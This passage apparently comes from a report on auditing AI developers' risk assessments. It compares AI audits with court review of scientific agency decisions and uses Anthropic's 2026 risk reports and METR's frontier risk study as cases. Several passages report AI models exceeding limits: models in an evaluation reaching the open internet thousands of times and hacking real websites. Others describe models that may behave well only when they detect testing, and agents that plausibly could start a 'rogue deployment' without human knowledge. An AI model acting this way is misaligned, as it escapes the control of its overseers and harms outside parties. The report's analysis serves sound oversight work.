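So a court will let an agency put a single number on something that nobody can measure. But lawyers who quote only the third reason make the case sound more permissive than it was. The Commission had admitted the uncertainty, disclosed the scientific literature that showed it, and offset an optimistic figure with pessimistic ones, all of which a judge can check without knowing any geology.

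### The link between facts and choice

Eighteen days later the same justices ruled against an agency, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had ordered carmakers to fit passive restraints, which protect occupants without any action on their part. Carmakers could choose between airbags and automatic seatbelts. By 1981 it was clear that they would put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, and that most of these belts could be left detached. The agency then doubted that its rule would raise belt use by much, and rescinded it.

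All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court faulted the agency for never considering the obvious alternative of requiring airbags, but they split five to four on the detachable belts. The majority thought the agency had dismissed the belts' benefits too quickly, because it ignored a critical difference between them and manual belts. A manual belt protects only people who buckle it on every trip, while a detachable automatic belt stays in use until someone disconnects it. The laziness that keeps people from buckling manual belts would keep many of them from disconnecting automatic ones.

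In surveys of cars that already had automatic belts, drivers used them more than twice as often as drivers used manual belts. The agency answered that the buyers of those cars were unusual, and that the cars had a device that kept them from starting until the belt was fastened. The Court accepted this answer, holding that whether a field study generalises is a question for the agency's experts, and one on which judges should be most reluctant to intrude. But discounting the surveys only left the agency without reliable evidence of an increase in belt use. The agency still needed a reason to expect no increase, and citing "substantial uncertainty" did not provide one.

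A developer that explains away its model's high virology score is in the same position. The explanation may well be right, but it only removes one piece of evidence that the model is dangerous, and the developer still needs evidence that the model is safe.

*The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) describes the ruling as a demanding version of a duty that courts have imposed for over a century. An agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It fails if it relies on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view. Lawyers call this hard-look review because the lower courts, which had developed the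 approach in the preceding years, wanted to see that the agency had taken a hard look at the problem.

A court that finds such a defect normally sends the decision back to the agency rather than making it itself. The court also may not supply a good reason that the agency failed to give. In the seatbelt case, the Department of Transportation reconsidered and issued a new passive restraint rule in 1984.

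The two 1983 decisions can be reconciled. The nuclear regulators made a contestable prediction and said what was uncertain about it, while the road safety regulators cited uncertainty without explaining how it justified their decision. American courts defer heavily to an agency's prediction once the agency has explained its reasoning. How much explanation is enough remains a matter of judgement. The justices split five to four over the detachable belts, and the four dissenters applied the same standard to the same record and found the agency's explanation adequate.

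### When the specialists disagree

Unlike the previous two cases, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) centered on a disagreement between experts. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon and had already supplemented its environmental impact statement once when opponents of the dam pointed to two new documents. In the first, biologists at the state's fish and wildlife department argued that the dam would harm fish downstream. The second was a federal soil survey suggesting that the water below the dam would be muddier than the Corps had predicted. The Corps considered both documents and decided they were not significant enough to require a second supplement. A court of appeals ruled that the new information was probably accurate and that the Corps' experts had evaluated it carelessly.

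The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. According to ELR's summary of *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), it applied the arbitrary-and-capricious standard and treated the dispute as a factual one that called for expertise. When specialists disagree, an agency may rely on "the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts", even if a judge would find the other side more persuasive. The court of appeals had in effect decided which scientists were better, which the WTO's Appellate Body later told trade panels not to do.

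In such disputes, an agency can rely on its own experts only if they are qualified and their opinions are reasonable. The Court also warned that judges should not defer automatically and should read the record to satisfy themselves that the agency made a reasoned decision about how significant the new information was. The Corps passed because, besides having qualified experts, which would not have been enough, it had examined the two documents and explained why it discounted them.

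*Marsh* supports letting the six virologists' rating of "low" stand, even though the auditor's own adviser chose "moderate", provided that the six have addressed the adviser's concerns.

### What *Loper Bright* ended and what it left alone

For forty years American courts also deferred to agencies on what the law meant. Under *Chevron* (1984), if a statute was ambiguous, a court accepted any permissible reading by the agency that administered it. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may learn from the agency's reading, particularly where it draws on facts the agency knows well, but they don't have to accept it.

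Courts must still defer to government scientists on questions of fact. The Court noted that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires deferential review of an agency's factfinding and policymaking. *Baltimore Gas*, *State Farm* and *Marsh* all concern such questions and remain good law.

The change does make a court's classification of a question matter more. *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, points out that before 2024 an agency got some deference whether the question was one of law, fact or discretion, so the classification seldom mattered. The comment cites a 2008 study by Thomas Miles and Cass Sunstein, which found that judges upheld the agencies studied about 64% of the time, both when reviewing an interpretation of a statute and when reviewing a decision for arbitrariness. Now an agency gets no deference if the court calls the question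 legal and a great deal if it calls the question factual.

*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) was an early test. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah, after publishing an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. The board noted there that activities the railway made possible might amount to about 0.8% of national greenhouse gas emissions, but it did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining. A court of appeals thought these effects were foreseeable and annulled the approval.

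The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, agreed that the meaning of the word "detailed" in the National Environmental Policy Act is a question of law. But whether a particular statement is detailed enough is mainly a question of fact, on which courts should give the agency "substantial deference" as long as it stays within a "broad zone of reasonableness". He applied the same deference to the agency's choice of which effects to study. He also ruled that courts need not overturn a project's approval because of a flawed statement unless there is reason to think that a better one might have changed the agency's decision. Three justices agreed with the result on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully have refused the railway because of the oil, so studying the oil would have made no difference.

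The comment in the Harvard Law Review calls the classification arbitrary, because the Court could as easily have decided for itself what a "detailed" statement contains and gave only a few sentences of explanation for not doing so. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) criticises the Court for extending deference too far. *Baltimore Gas* reserved extra deference for speculative, predictive or scientific judgements, but the Court now applies it to nearly every choice an agency makes in an environmental statement, including what to cover. The Columbia analysis argues that ordinary review should still apply where a gap in the statement means the agency ignored a relevant factor or failed to explain its decision.

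American agencies currently have wide latitude on scientific questions and none on the meaning of their statutes. In environmental cases, they also have a good deal of latitude in deciding how far to trace a project's effects. That latitude doesn't carry over well to AI risk assessments. The environmental statute requires agencies only to study effects, not to prevent them, and the board had no authority over drilling or refining. Neither reason applies to a developer whose assessment leaves out a way its own product could cause harm.

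### Manifest error in the European Union

In the European Union, the General Court hears most challenges to regulatory decisions first, and the Court of Justice hears appeals on points of law. Neither may replace a regulator's assessment of complex scientific facts with its own. They ask whether the regulator made a "manifest error of assessment", misused its powers, or clearly exceeded its discretion. In doing so, the judges look beyond obvious mistakes. They check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it can support the regulator's conclusion, and whether the regulator considered everything relevant.

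The leading case on scientific advice is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). Farmers were adding the antibiotic virginiamycin to animal feed to make livestock grow faster, and the EU banned the practice because it feared that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. Pfizer, which made the antibiotic, claimed that the EU had made errors in assessing and managing the risk and had misused the precautionary principle, among other things. The court rejected every claim, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's summary of the case.

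The court still required the EU's institutions to obtain a scientific risk assessment before they took preventive action on something as complex as feed additives, as the commentary *Precautionary Principle* explains. They had to have experts carry it out, and the experts' advice must rest on "the principles of excellence, independence and transparency". Roughly, the advisers must be good at the relevant science, have no stake in the answer, and work in a way that others can follow. The assessment need not prove that the harm will occur, but it must show more than a hypothetical risk.

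*Pfizer* is unusual because the EU's own scientific committee had disagreed with the ban. It had concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that had raised the concern. The institutions used parts of the committee's analysis, added reports from other bodies, and reached the opposite conclusion. The court allowed this on the condition that an institution that departs from its experts' opinion must explain why, giving reasons of a scientific level at least equal to that of the opinion. But the institutions alone could decide how much risk to accept.

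### How far the judges went into titanium dioxide

A long dispute about titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paints, medicines, food and toys, tested the rule that courts must not replace the regulator's assessment with their own. The Court of Justice of the European Union summarises the dispute in its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025). In 2016 a French agency proposed that the EU classify the substance as a presumed carcinogen when inhaled. A year later the Committee for Risk Assessment, a body of experts at the European Chemicals Agency, supported the lower classification of suspected carcinogen. In 2019 the European Commission adopted that classification for powders containing at least 1% of very fine particles, and manufacturers and users of the pigment sued.

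Much depended on a single study, in which rats developed lung tumours after breathing titanium dioxide. Cells in the lung clear away inhaled dust, but a large enough dose fills them up and clearance fails. The animal may then develop tumours that are weak evidence of the substance's effects at lower doses. The study was therefore reliable only if the rats' lungs had not been excessively overloaded.

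The committee calculated the load and found it acceptable. It worked out the volume of the dust by dividing its mass by the standard density of individual titanium dioxide particles. But the smallest particles clump together with gaps between them, so a clump is less dense than a solid particle and takes up more room for the same mass. As an invented example, suppose the committee calculated that the dust filled 40% of the available volume in the cells. If the clumps were half as dense as the particles, the true figure would be 80%, and the study might be worthless.

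In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. Its main finding, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, was that the committee had made a manifest error in treating the study as sufficiently reliable, so the classification lacked the required reliable and acceptable studies. France and the Commission appealed. In an independent opinion to the Court of Justice, Advocate General Ćapeta recommended overturning the annulment, according to Mondaq's *Titanium Dioxide*. She thought the General Court had annulled the classification because it disagreed with how the experts had assessed the relevant factors, not because they had left any out.

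On 1 August 2025, the Court of Justice agreed with Ćapeta that the General Court had "exceeded the limits of its judicial review". Whether the committee's density value was appropriate, given that the particles clump, was a scientific question that the General Court should not have answered. The Court of Justice still upheld the annulment, because the committee had not examined whether clumping affected the calculation and so had not taken all the relevant factors into account when it assessed the study.

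The General Court had also ruled that titanium dioxide does not have the "intrinsic property" of causing cancer, as the classification rules require. The Court of Justice did not examine the appeal on this point, because the General Court had made that ruling only for completeness and the annulment stood without it. It also did not find that the powder is safe to inhale. The manufacturers won because the Commission had relied on a committee's incomplete assessment.

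The Court drew a fine line. To find that the committee should have considered clumping, the judges had to accept that clumping affects density and that density affects how far the study can be trusted. Both are scientific propositions, though apparently uncontroversial. The judges avoided saying how much difference the clumping made. So it seems the committee could have saved the classification by discussing clumping and giving a plausible reason for keeping the standard density, even one that the manufacturers' toxicologists thought wrong.

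The test for manifest error limits how far a regulator can protect a decision by adding a perfunctory paragraph about every awkward fact, since reasons that can't support the conclusion still fail. A court also has less reason to defer to a committee that never considered clumping, because there is no expert opinion on the point. If the committee considered the objection and rejected it, the court has two scientific opinions and no good way to choose between them.

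### Whaling and the fit between means and aims

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, had to decide in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) whether a Japanese whaling programme was for scientific research. A moratorium on commercial whaling had applied since the 1980s, but the whaling convention lets a state permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan relied on this exception for JARPA II, a programme it began in the Southern Ocean in 2005. Australia sued, arguing that the programme was in fact commercial whaling.

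The judges asked whether the design and implementation of Japan's research programme were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. They did not treat Japan's own view of the programme as decisive. They also declined to judge whether the research aims had scientific merit or importance, or whether Japan had chosen the best way to pursue them. By the end of the case, Japan also accepted an objective test, using the wording of the WTO's *Continued Suspension* ruling on coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence.

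This let the Court judge Japan's conduct against Japan's own aims. Under JARPA II, Japan planned to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. It had taken at most about 440 minke whales a year under the previous programme, for rather similar research, and did not adequately explain why it now needed so many more. The Court found no evidence that, when setting these numbers, Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing. Japan's own expert witness conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they set their sample sizes.

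The programme also differed greatly from the plan. In its first seven seasons it killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks, though one of its main aims was to model competition between whale species. It killed far fewer minke whales than planned too. Some of the reasons were outside Japan's control, such as a fire on a ship and sabotage by activists. But Japan kept the targets and insisted that the smaller catch still produced useful results. The Court reasoned that, if this was true, the targets were larger than the research needed. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which related to the programme's objectives.

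The Court accepted that JARPA II involved activities that could broadly be called scientific research. But it held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits did not fall within the exception, because the evidence did not establish that the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for its stated aims. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits. It made no finding that Japan had acted in bad faith, and noted that a programme can be scientific even if a government also has other reasons for running it.

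American and European judges mostly review documents, but the judges in the whaling case compared a document with Japan's practice over eight years. Much of the most damaging evidence came from differences between the two. The judges needed little marine biology to find these differences because they could check Japan's practice against the targets it had set itself.

### What each court accepts, checks and rejects

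| Court | Accepts on trust | Checks | Fatal defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Supreme Court | Predictions in the agency's field; its choice between qualified experts; in environmental statements, much of the scope and detail | Whether the agency examined the data and connected the facts to its choice | Ignoring an important aspect or an obvious alternative; contradicting the evidence; giving no adequate reason |
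| EU courts | The weight the regulator gives to complex evidence; the level of risk it accepts | Whether the advice was excellent, independent and transparent; whether the regulator considered every relevant factor | A conclusion that the evidence can't support; a relevant factor left out; overruling the experts without equally good science |
| International Court of Justice | The merit and importance of the state's research aims | Whether design and practice are reasonable in relation to those aims | In the whaling case, the combined effect of unexplained sample sizes, unexamined alternatives, and targets that outlived the practice |

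In all these cases the body under review was a public authority with a legal mandate. Congress charged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with licensing reactors, EU law empowers the Commission to classify chemicals, and the whaling convention lets each member state issue permits. A judge who substitutes a personal view takes the decision away from the body legally authorised to make it. This is a reason for restraint even where the judge has excellent advisers and might get the science right.

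*Loper Bright* shows that a legal mandate can matter more than expertise. The Supreme Court concluded that the law gives judges the task of interpreting statutes, even when an agency has administered a statute for decades and may well understand it better. The *Pfizer* court made a similar point about scientific committees. It said their members have scientific legitimacy but no democratic legitimacy or political responsibility, so they can advise on a ban but can't impose one.

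A mandate also comes with duties. The board that approved the Utah railway held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments before it published its statement, and it had to defend its reasons in court. Ministers and commissioners answer to parliaments. Judges who defer to such bodies leave the decision with people whom the public can question and eventually replace. Deference based on competence could extend to any good assessor, but deference based on a mandate does not extend to a private developer unless a law gives the developer a mandate.

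## Deciding how deeply to review each part of an AI risk assessment

Developers usually lack a regulator's legal mandate, so an auditor can't simply defer to them as much as a court would defer to a regulator. The auditor has to decide how much weight to give the developer's knowledge on each point. That knowledge should count for more in judging whether an amateur would fail in the laboratory than in establishing whether somebody switched the filter on.

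### The case for deferring to the developer

The case for deference begins with the fact that a developer knows its own systems best. It trained the model, has watched it fail, and employs the people who built the safeguards. An outsider with a few weeks of access will misunderstand some things and raise some alarms that an engineer could quickly dispel. This is mainly a reason to ask the engineer, since the auditor can accept a good explanation on its merits without deferring. The auditor needs to defer only on what the developer knows but can't show or explain, and there the developer's commercial interest can bias its judgment. A developer earns nothing from a model it holds back, and a competitor may release first. Even honest staff may look less hard for reasons to delay a launch they expect in two weeks.

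Developers also know less about their systems than the premise suggests. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, describes an evaluation in which models had open internet access 141,006 times when they should have had none. In three incidents, they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when similar events at OpenAI prompted it to go back and look.

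A second premise, that auditors have few staff, is true, and an auditor that tries to check everything won't check anything well. The shortage is a reason to choose carefully what to check and to say what was left out, but it doesn't make an unchecked claim more likely to be true. Developers also partly control how much an auditor can check, since they decide how much time and access it gets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests subcontracting and consortia where one organisation lacks the expertise.

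The third premise concerns responsibility. Suppose an auditor changes the developer's risk rating from "low" to "moderate" and proposes a stronger filter, the developer installs it, and somebody still makes the virus. The auditor and the developer can then blame each other. Courts mostly avoid this problem by sending a defective decision back instead of rewriting it, and auditors can do the same. So the premise counts against rewriting an assessment, but hardly against examining it closely. Deference can also blur responsibility, because if the auditor accepted everything, the developer can point to that endorsement.

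It also matters whom the responsible party answers to, and a developer answers mainly to its owners. Anthropic has an additional body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. The Trust had not used that power for the August report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

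### How deference failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has tried a strong form of deference for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to examine every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises employees of the manufacturer to approve many parts on the FAA's behalf, while the manufacturer continues to pay them.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the aircraft's nose down in some conditions. A false reading from a single sensor could trigger it repeatedly. By the end of certification, a Boeing unit was approving the safety assessment that covered MCAS. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

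Boeing had rated an unintended activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". A higher rating would have required stricter analysis and made it harder to justify relying on one sensor. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this in a simulator by moving the tail, but without the cockpit alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator test in which one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the outcome catastrophic.

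During certification, Boeing also raised the amount MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and did not update all the certification documents. In 2019 a review panel drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS, and had not been involved enough, to assess Boeing's work on it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

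These reviews show where the FAA could have caught the error. Without forming its own opinion about how pilots behave, it could have asked for the current range of movement or whether the simulator tests had included the alarms. The reviews don't show that delegation always fails. American airlines had an excellent safety record under the same system, and Congress kept delegation when it tightened the FAA's oversight in 2020.

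### A different depth for each part

The errors on the MAX were of three kinds. The range of movement was a matter of fact, the pilots' reaction time was an expert estimate, and the "major" rating was an inference from both. The assessment also depended on the level of safety an airliner must reach, which the FAA's rules had already set. An AI risk assessment has the same four parts, and the virology example from earlier in the report can show how to handle each one.

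| Part | Example | Depth of review |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable facts | The filter screens every request to the model | The auditor checks for itself and gives the developer's word little weight |
| Expert estimates | An amateur would still fail in the laboratory | Reasonableness review: the auditor asks for competence, evidence and reasons, but does not substitute its own estimate |
| Inference | Amateurs fail and the filter works, so the risk is low | The auditor follows every step afresh |
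| Acceptable level of risk | "Low" is low enough to release | The auditor reports who chose the level and whether it moved, and does not choose another |

### Facts: the classifier that was not running

Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations, to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. In August 2026 it disclosed that until April 2026 the classifiers had not screened any conversations on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. According to thezvi, the disclosure is in section 4.5.8.2.2 of the risk report. About 50,000 people had this unscreened access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the same figures.

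A flag meant for internal use caused the gap. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the gap without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concedes, in passages The Next Web quotes, that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker.

Six excellent virologists would not have helped find this gap. They could have been right about amateurs, and the tests of the classifier could have been accurate, while tens of thousands of people used the models without it. Testing the public product would not have revealed the gap either, because the classifier worked there. An auditor would have had to ask which traffic the classifier covered.

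An auditor could answer that question with two checks, neither of which requires knowledge of virology. The first is to take a list of every route by which a person can reach the model, send a forbidden request down each one, and see whether the classifier blocked and logged it. But the developer supplies that list and may leave routes out. The Next Web quotes Anthropic as saying that its February 2026 report had not considered the feedback platforms as a risk surface at all. The second check, which accountants use to find omissions, is to compare two independent records of the same thing. If the raw transcripts show 133 million more exchanges than the classifier's records do, someone has to explain the difference.

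Anthropic then looked for misuse. It used one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to screen every human message from the period, which flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately try to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 exercise transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

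This is reassuring only if Sonnet 5 missed little, and reading what it flagged can't establish that. Reading a random sample of the rest wouldn't help much. If staff read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing dangerous, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 was dangerous (the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size). Out of 133 million, that could still be up to about 133,000 dangerous exchanges. A better test would be to plant, say, 200 conversations known to be dangerous among the transcripts and count how many the model catches. An auditor could run this test or ask the developer to run it.

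Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That argument relies on an expert estimate that a short conversation gives an attacker little help. In the same commentary, thezvi doubts that estimate, since an attacker may be stuck on only one or two points. Anthropic did raise its February risk judgement from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that other such gaps exist.

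There is a reasonable argument for leaving most fact-finding to the developer. In a LessWrong post, Buck, of Redwood Research, suspects that outsiders should generate only a small share of the facts in a risk analysis, because producing facts and analysing them take different skills. A risk report contains hundreds of facts, and for most of them, an error would not change the conclusion. An auditor who accepts Buck's view should still verify the facts that would change it, such as whether the main safeguard is running, and hire a specialist where the check needs one.

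### Expert estimates: ask for reasons, not a better number

Auditors should review expert estimates less strictly, because the auditor's own expert may be no better at making them than the developer's. The estimates still need supporting reasons, which many of Australia's estimates in the apples case lacked.

The estimates in AI risk reports can rest on very little evidence. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of what its models could do on their own were saturated. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that the company therefore based its finding about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The staff may well have been right that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of an entry-level researcher, and few outsiders were better placed to know. An auditor applying reasonableness review would ask for the wording of the question,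 how Anthropic chose the 16, and what each of them answered, rather than run its own survey.

In the August report Anthropic put numbers on the chance of a catastrophe from a novel biological weapon. As thezvi relays them, each capable group has a 1–10% chance of attempting such a weapon and a 1–10% chance of succeeding if it tries, and there is a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these gives, for one group over a decade,

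The product ranges from 1 in 200,000 (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05) to 1 in 500 (0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20).

Ten such groups would make it 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the range thezvi reports from Anthropic. The commentary calls several inputs too low, particularly the chances of a large state trying and of an accidental release.

The auditor can check what supports each number and whether the number of groups has a basis without deciding who is right. Because the high end of the range is 400 times the low end, it can then check whether the conclusion holds across the whole range. The conclusion may not hold at 1 in 50 per decade, or 0.2% a year. Anthropic itself estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, so a 0.2% chance could still mean tens of billions.

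### The inference: follow every step

An auditor can follow a developer's argument without being able to make the estimates in it, so the auditor has little reason to defer on the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is easier to follow than most documents because it presents its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) as numbered claims.

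Claim 3 is that models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that appears across many situations and that Anthropic has missed. Each of the four sub-claims supporting it is weaker. Experience with earlier models and the assessment of the current ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately bad training and a review of the training actually used each make it "somewhat unlikely".

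Weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they are fairly independent. Suppose an auditor starts at even odds that a model is sound or misaligned, and each of the four findings is three times as likely if the model is sound. If the findings are independent, the odds in favour of soundness rise to 81 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and the chance of misalignment falls to about 1%. If all four would fail for the same reason, they count as one finding, so the odds are only 3 to 1 and the chance of misalignment is 25%.

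One obvious candidate for a shared reason is that a model that can tell when someone is testing it may behave well in every test, including the tests of its predecessors. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its analysis and argues that it only partly undermines the alignment assessment. thezvi thinks it may undermine the assessment much more, especially if the model really is dangerous. The auditor can require Anthropic to say how independent the four reasons are without settling that dispute.

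An auditor can also check that the overall risk rating is no lower than the rating for any risk it includes. Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the summer's incidents, while saying that its arguments probably still supported "very low". But in Claim 8, it rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone tampering with the training data, as "low". As thezvi observes, that alone rules out an overall rating of "very low". If Anthropic answers that its overall rating covers only misalignment that arises by accident, the auditor should ask it to say so next to the rating.

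### The acceptable level of risk: report it, and report when it moves

The auditor leaves the acceptable level of risk to whoever set it but should watch for changes to it. In 2026, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons from AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The models might therefore have met the old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 applies the new wording and concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model does not meet the threshold.

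The new threshold has some merit. AI speeds up nearly all intellectual work, so before long every model would "significantly help" everyone, and the old wording would no longer distinguish between models. thezvi finds the new wording reasonable for the main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes to a weapon, and wants a much higher bar for loosening a rule when a model is about to cross it. An auditor doesn't need to take a side, but should report both thresholds, the result under each, the date of the change, and who approved it. Otherwise, a reader who sees only "threshold not crossed" will mistake a change in the rule for a finding about the model.

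### When a minority view argues for less caution

Much of this resembles the test from *Continued Suspension*, but one part of that trade rule is a poor fit for AI audits. The rule lets a government rely on a respected minority view. A developer might claim the same right to rely on a few respected virologists who don't consider a model dangerous, even when most virologists do.

The trade rule developed in disputes over governments that wanted more caution than their trading partners did. Exporters don't complain that a country lets too much in, so the tribunals had no reason to consider whether a minority view could justify less caution. A developer who cites the few reassuring virologists is using the rule to argue for less caution.

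The direction matters because the two possible mistakes differ in cost. Let H be the harm if the danger is real and nobody takes a precaution, C the cost of the precaution, and p the probability that the danger is real. If the precaution works, it is worth taking when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

Suppose the precaution costs 1% as much as the harm it would prevent. If a minority warns of danger, a 20% chance that they are right easily justifies the precaution. Leaving it out because a minority denies the danger would require a 99% chance that they are right, and a view backed by evidence that strong would seldom stay a minority view for long.

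*Marsh* is a partial exception because the Army Corps of Engineers relied on its own experts to go ahead with the dam rather than to stop it. But the Corps had a public mandate and had answered the objections.

The developer's best reply is that caution also does harm, and not only to its business. A filter that blocks dangerous biology also blocks some vaccine research, and people may die for lack of a vaccine. In the formula, C is then no longer small relative to H. The asymmetry disappears when C reaches half of H, and reverses if C grows further. Anthropic took this problem seriously enough to retrain a classifier. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company redefined what the filter should allow, consulted internal and external experts, and checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests while blocking far fewer harmless ones.

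The reply is sound, but its strength depends on the size of C, which a developer can measure by counting the legitimate researchers its filter turned away and asking what they were working on. If the developer shows that C is large, a respected minority view may be enough to justify relaxing a particular safeguard, especially one the developer could restore within days. If the developer only asserts that C is large, the auditor should ask, as the *Pfizer* court did, for reasons as scientifically sound as those on the other side. The auditor should also check the developer's estimate of C, because a company that sells access to the model profits from fewer refusals.

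### Reviewing the developer's argument or building another

Besides reviewing an argument that somebody else wrote, an auditor can write its own. Buck treats these as separate activities, and classes METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage as the first and METR's later study of four companies as the second.

That study is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR also ran its own tests and used public sources. It asked whether AI agents at these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and concluded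 that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to shut down. METR expected that to change substantially within months.

An auditor that builds its own argument chooses the threat model, so it can find a danger that the developer never considered. It can also cover companies that have published no argument to review. But building an argument does not make an auditor fully independent of the developer. METR still depended on the companies for much of what it knew about monitoring and internal use, so its conclusion is only partly de novo.

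METR also discloses that any company could leave the pilot at any point without the public learning of it, and could remove its own non-public information from the report. METR says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusion, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. But the companies could not veto the report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements.

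A reviewer is under the same pressure to stay on good terms with the companies as an auditor who writes an independent argument. But readers can compare a review with the developer's text and see which claims the reviewer passed over. They have no such text to check an independent argument against. They also can't learn from it whether the developer reasons well, which they need to know if they are going to rely on its next report.

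In most audits, the auditor should probably review the developer's argument after briefly sketching their own. Before opening the report, the auditor can spend a few days writing down who might cause harm, how they could reach the model, and what evidence would settle the matter. The auditor can then ask about anything on the list that the developer doesn't address. A list made this way in February 2026 could easily have included contractors.

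### How much an audit takes on trust

Readers of an audit also need to know how deep it went. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this, which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes from the company on trust.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, it sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole organisation. At AAL-3, it makes still fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 it can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything that matters. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They say nobody can yet carry out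 an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons.

The AAL scale is useful because it requires auditors to state their assumptions, but it gives the whole audit a single label. An auditor might inspect a company's security in depth, accept its virology claims without checking them, and label the audit AAL-2. A reader worried about viruses would learn more if the auditor stated separately how deeply it had reviewed the facts, the estimates, the inference and the judgment of acceptable risk.

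The top of the scale also concerns deception, but nothing suggests that Anthropic was deceiving anyone about its classifiers, since it did not know about the fault. The wider view that begins at AAL-2 would have helped. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor tests one component and draws a conclusion about the whole. Here the classifier itself worked, but a flag elsewhere in the company's systems kept it from running.

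## Checking the experts an assessment relies on

An oil company's accounts depend on how much oil it has left in the ground. A petroleum engineer, often on the company's payroll, estimates the reserves, and the accountant who audits the company can't redo the estimate. Financial auditors have the same problem with actuaries, property valuers and environmental engineers. Their profession has rules for relying on such experts, and most of those rules carry over to the six virologists.

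### What financial auditors have to check

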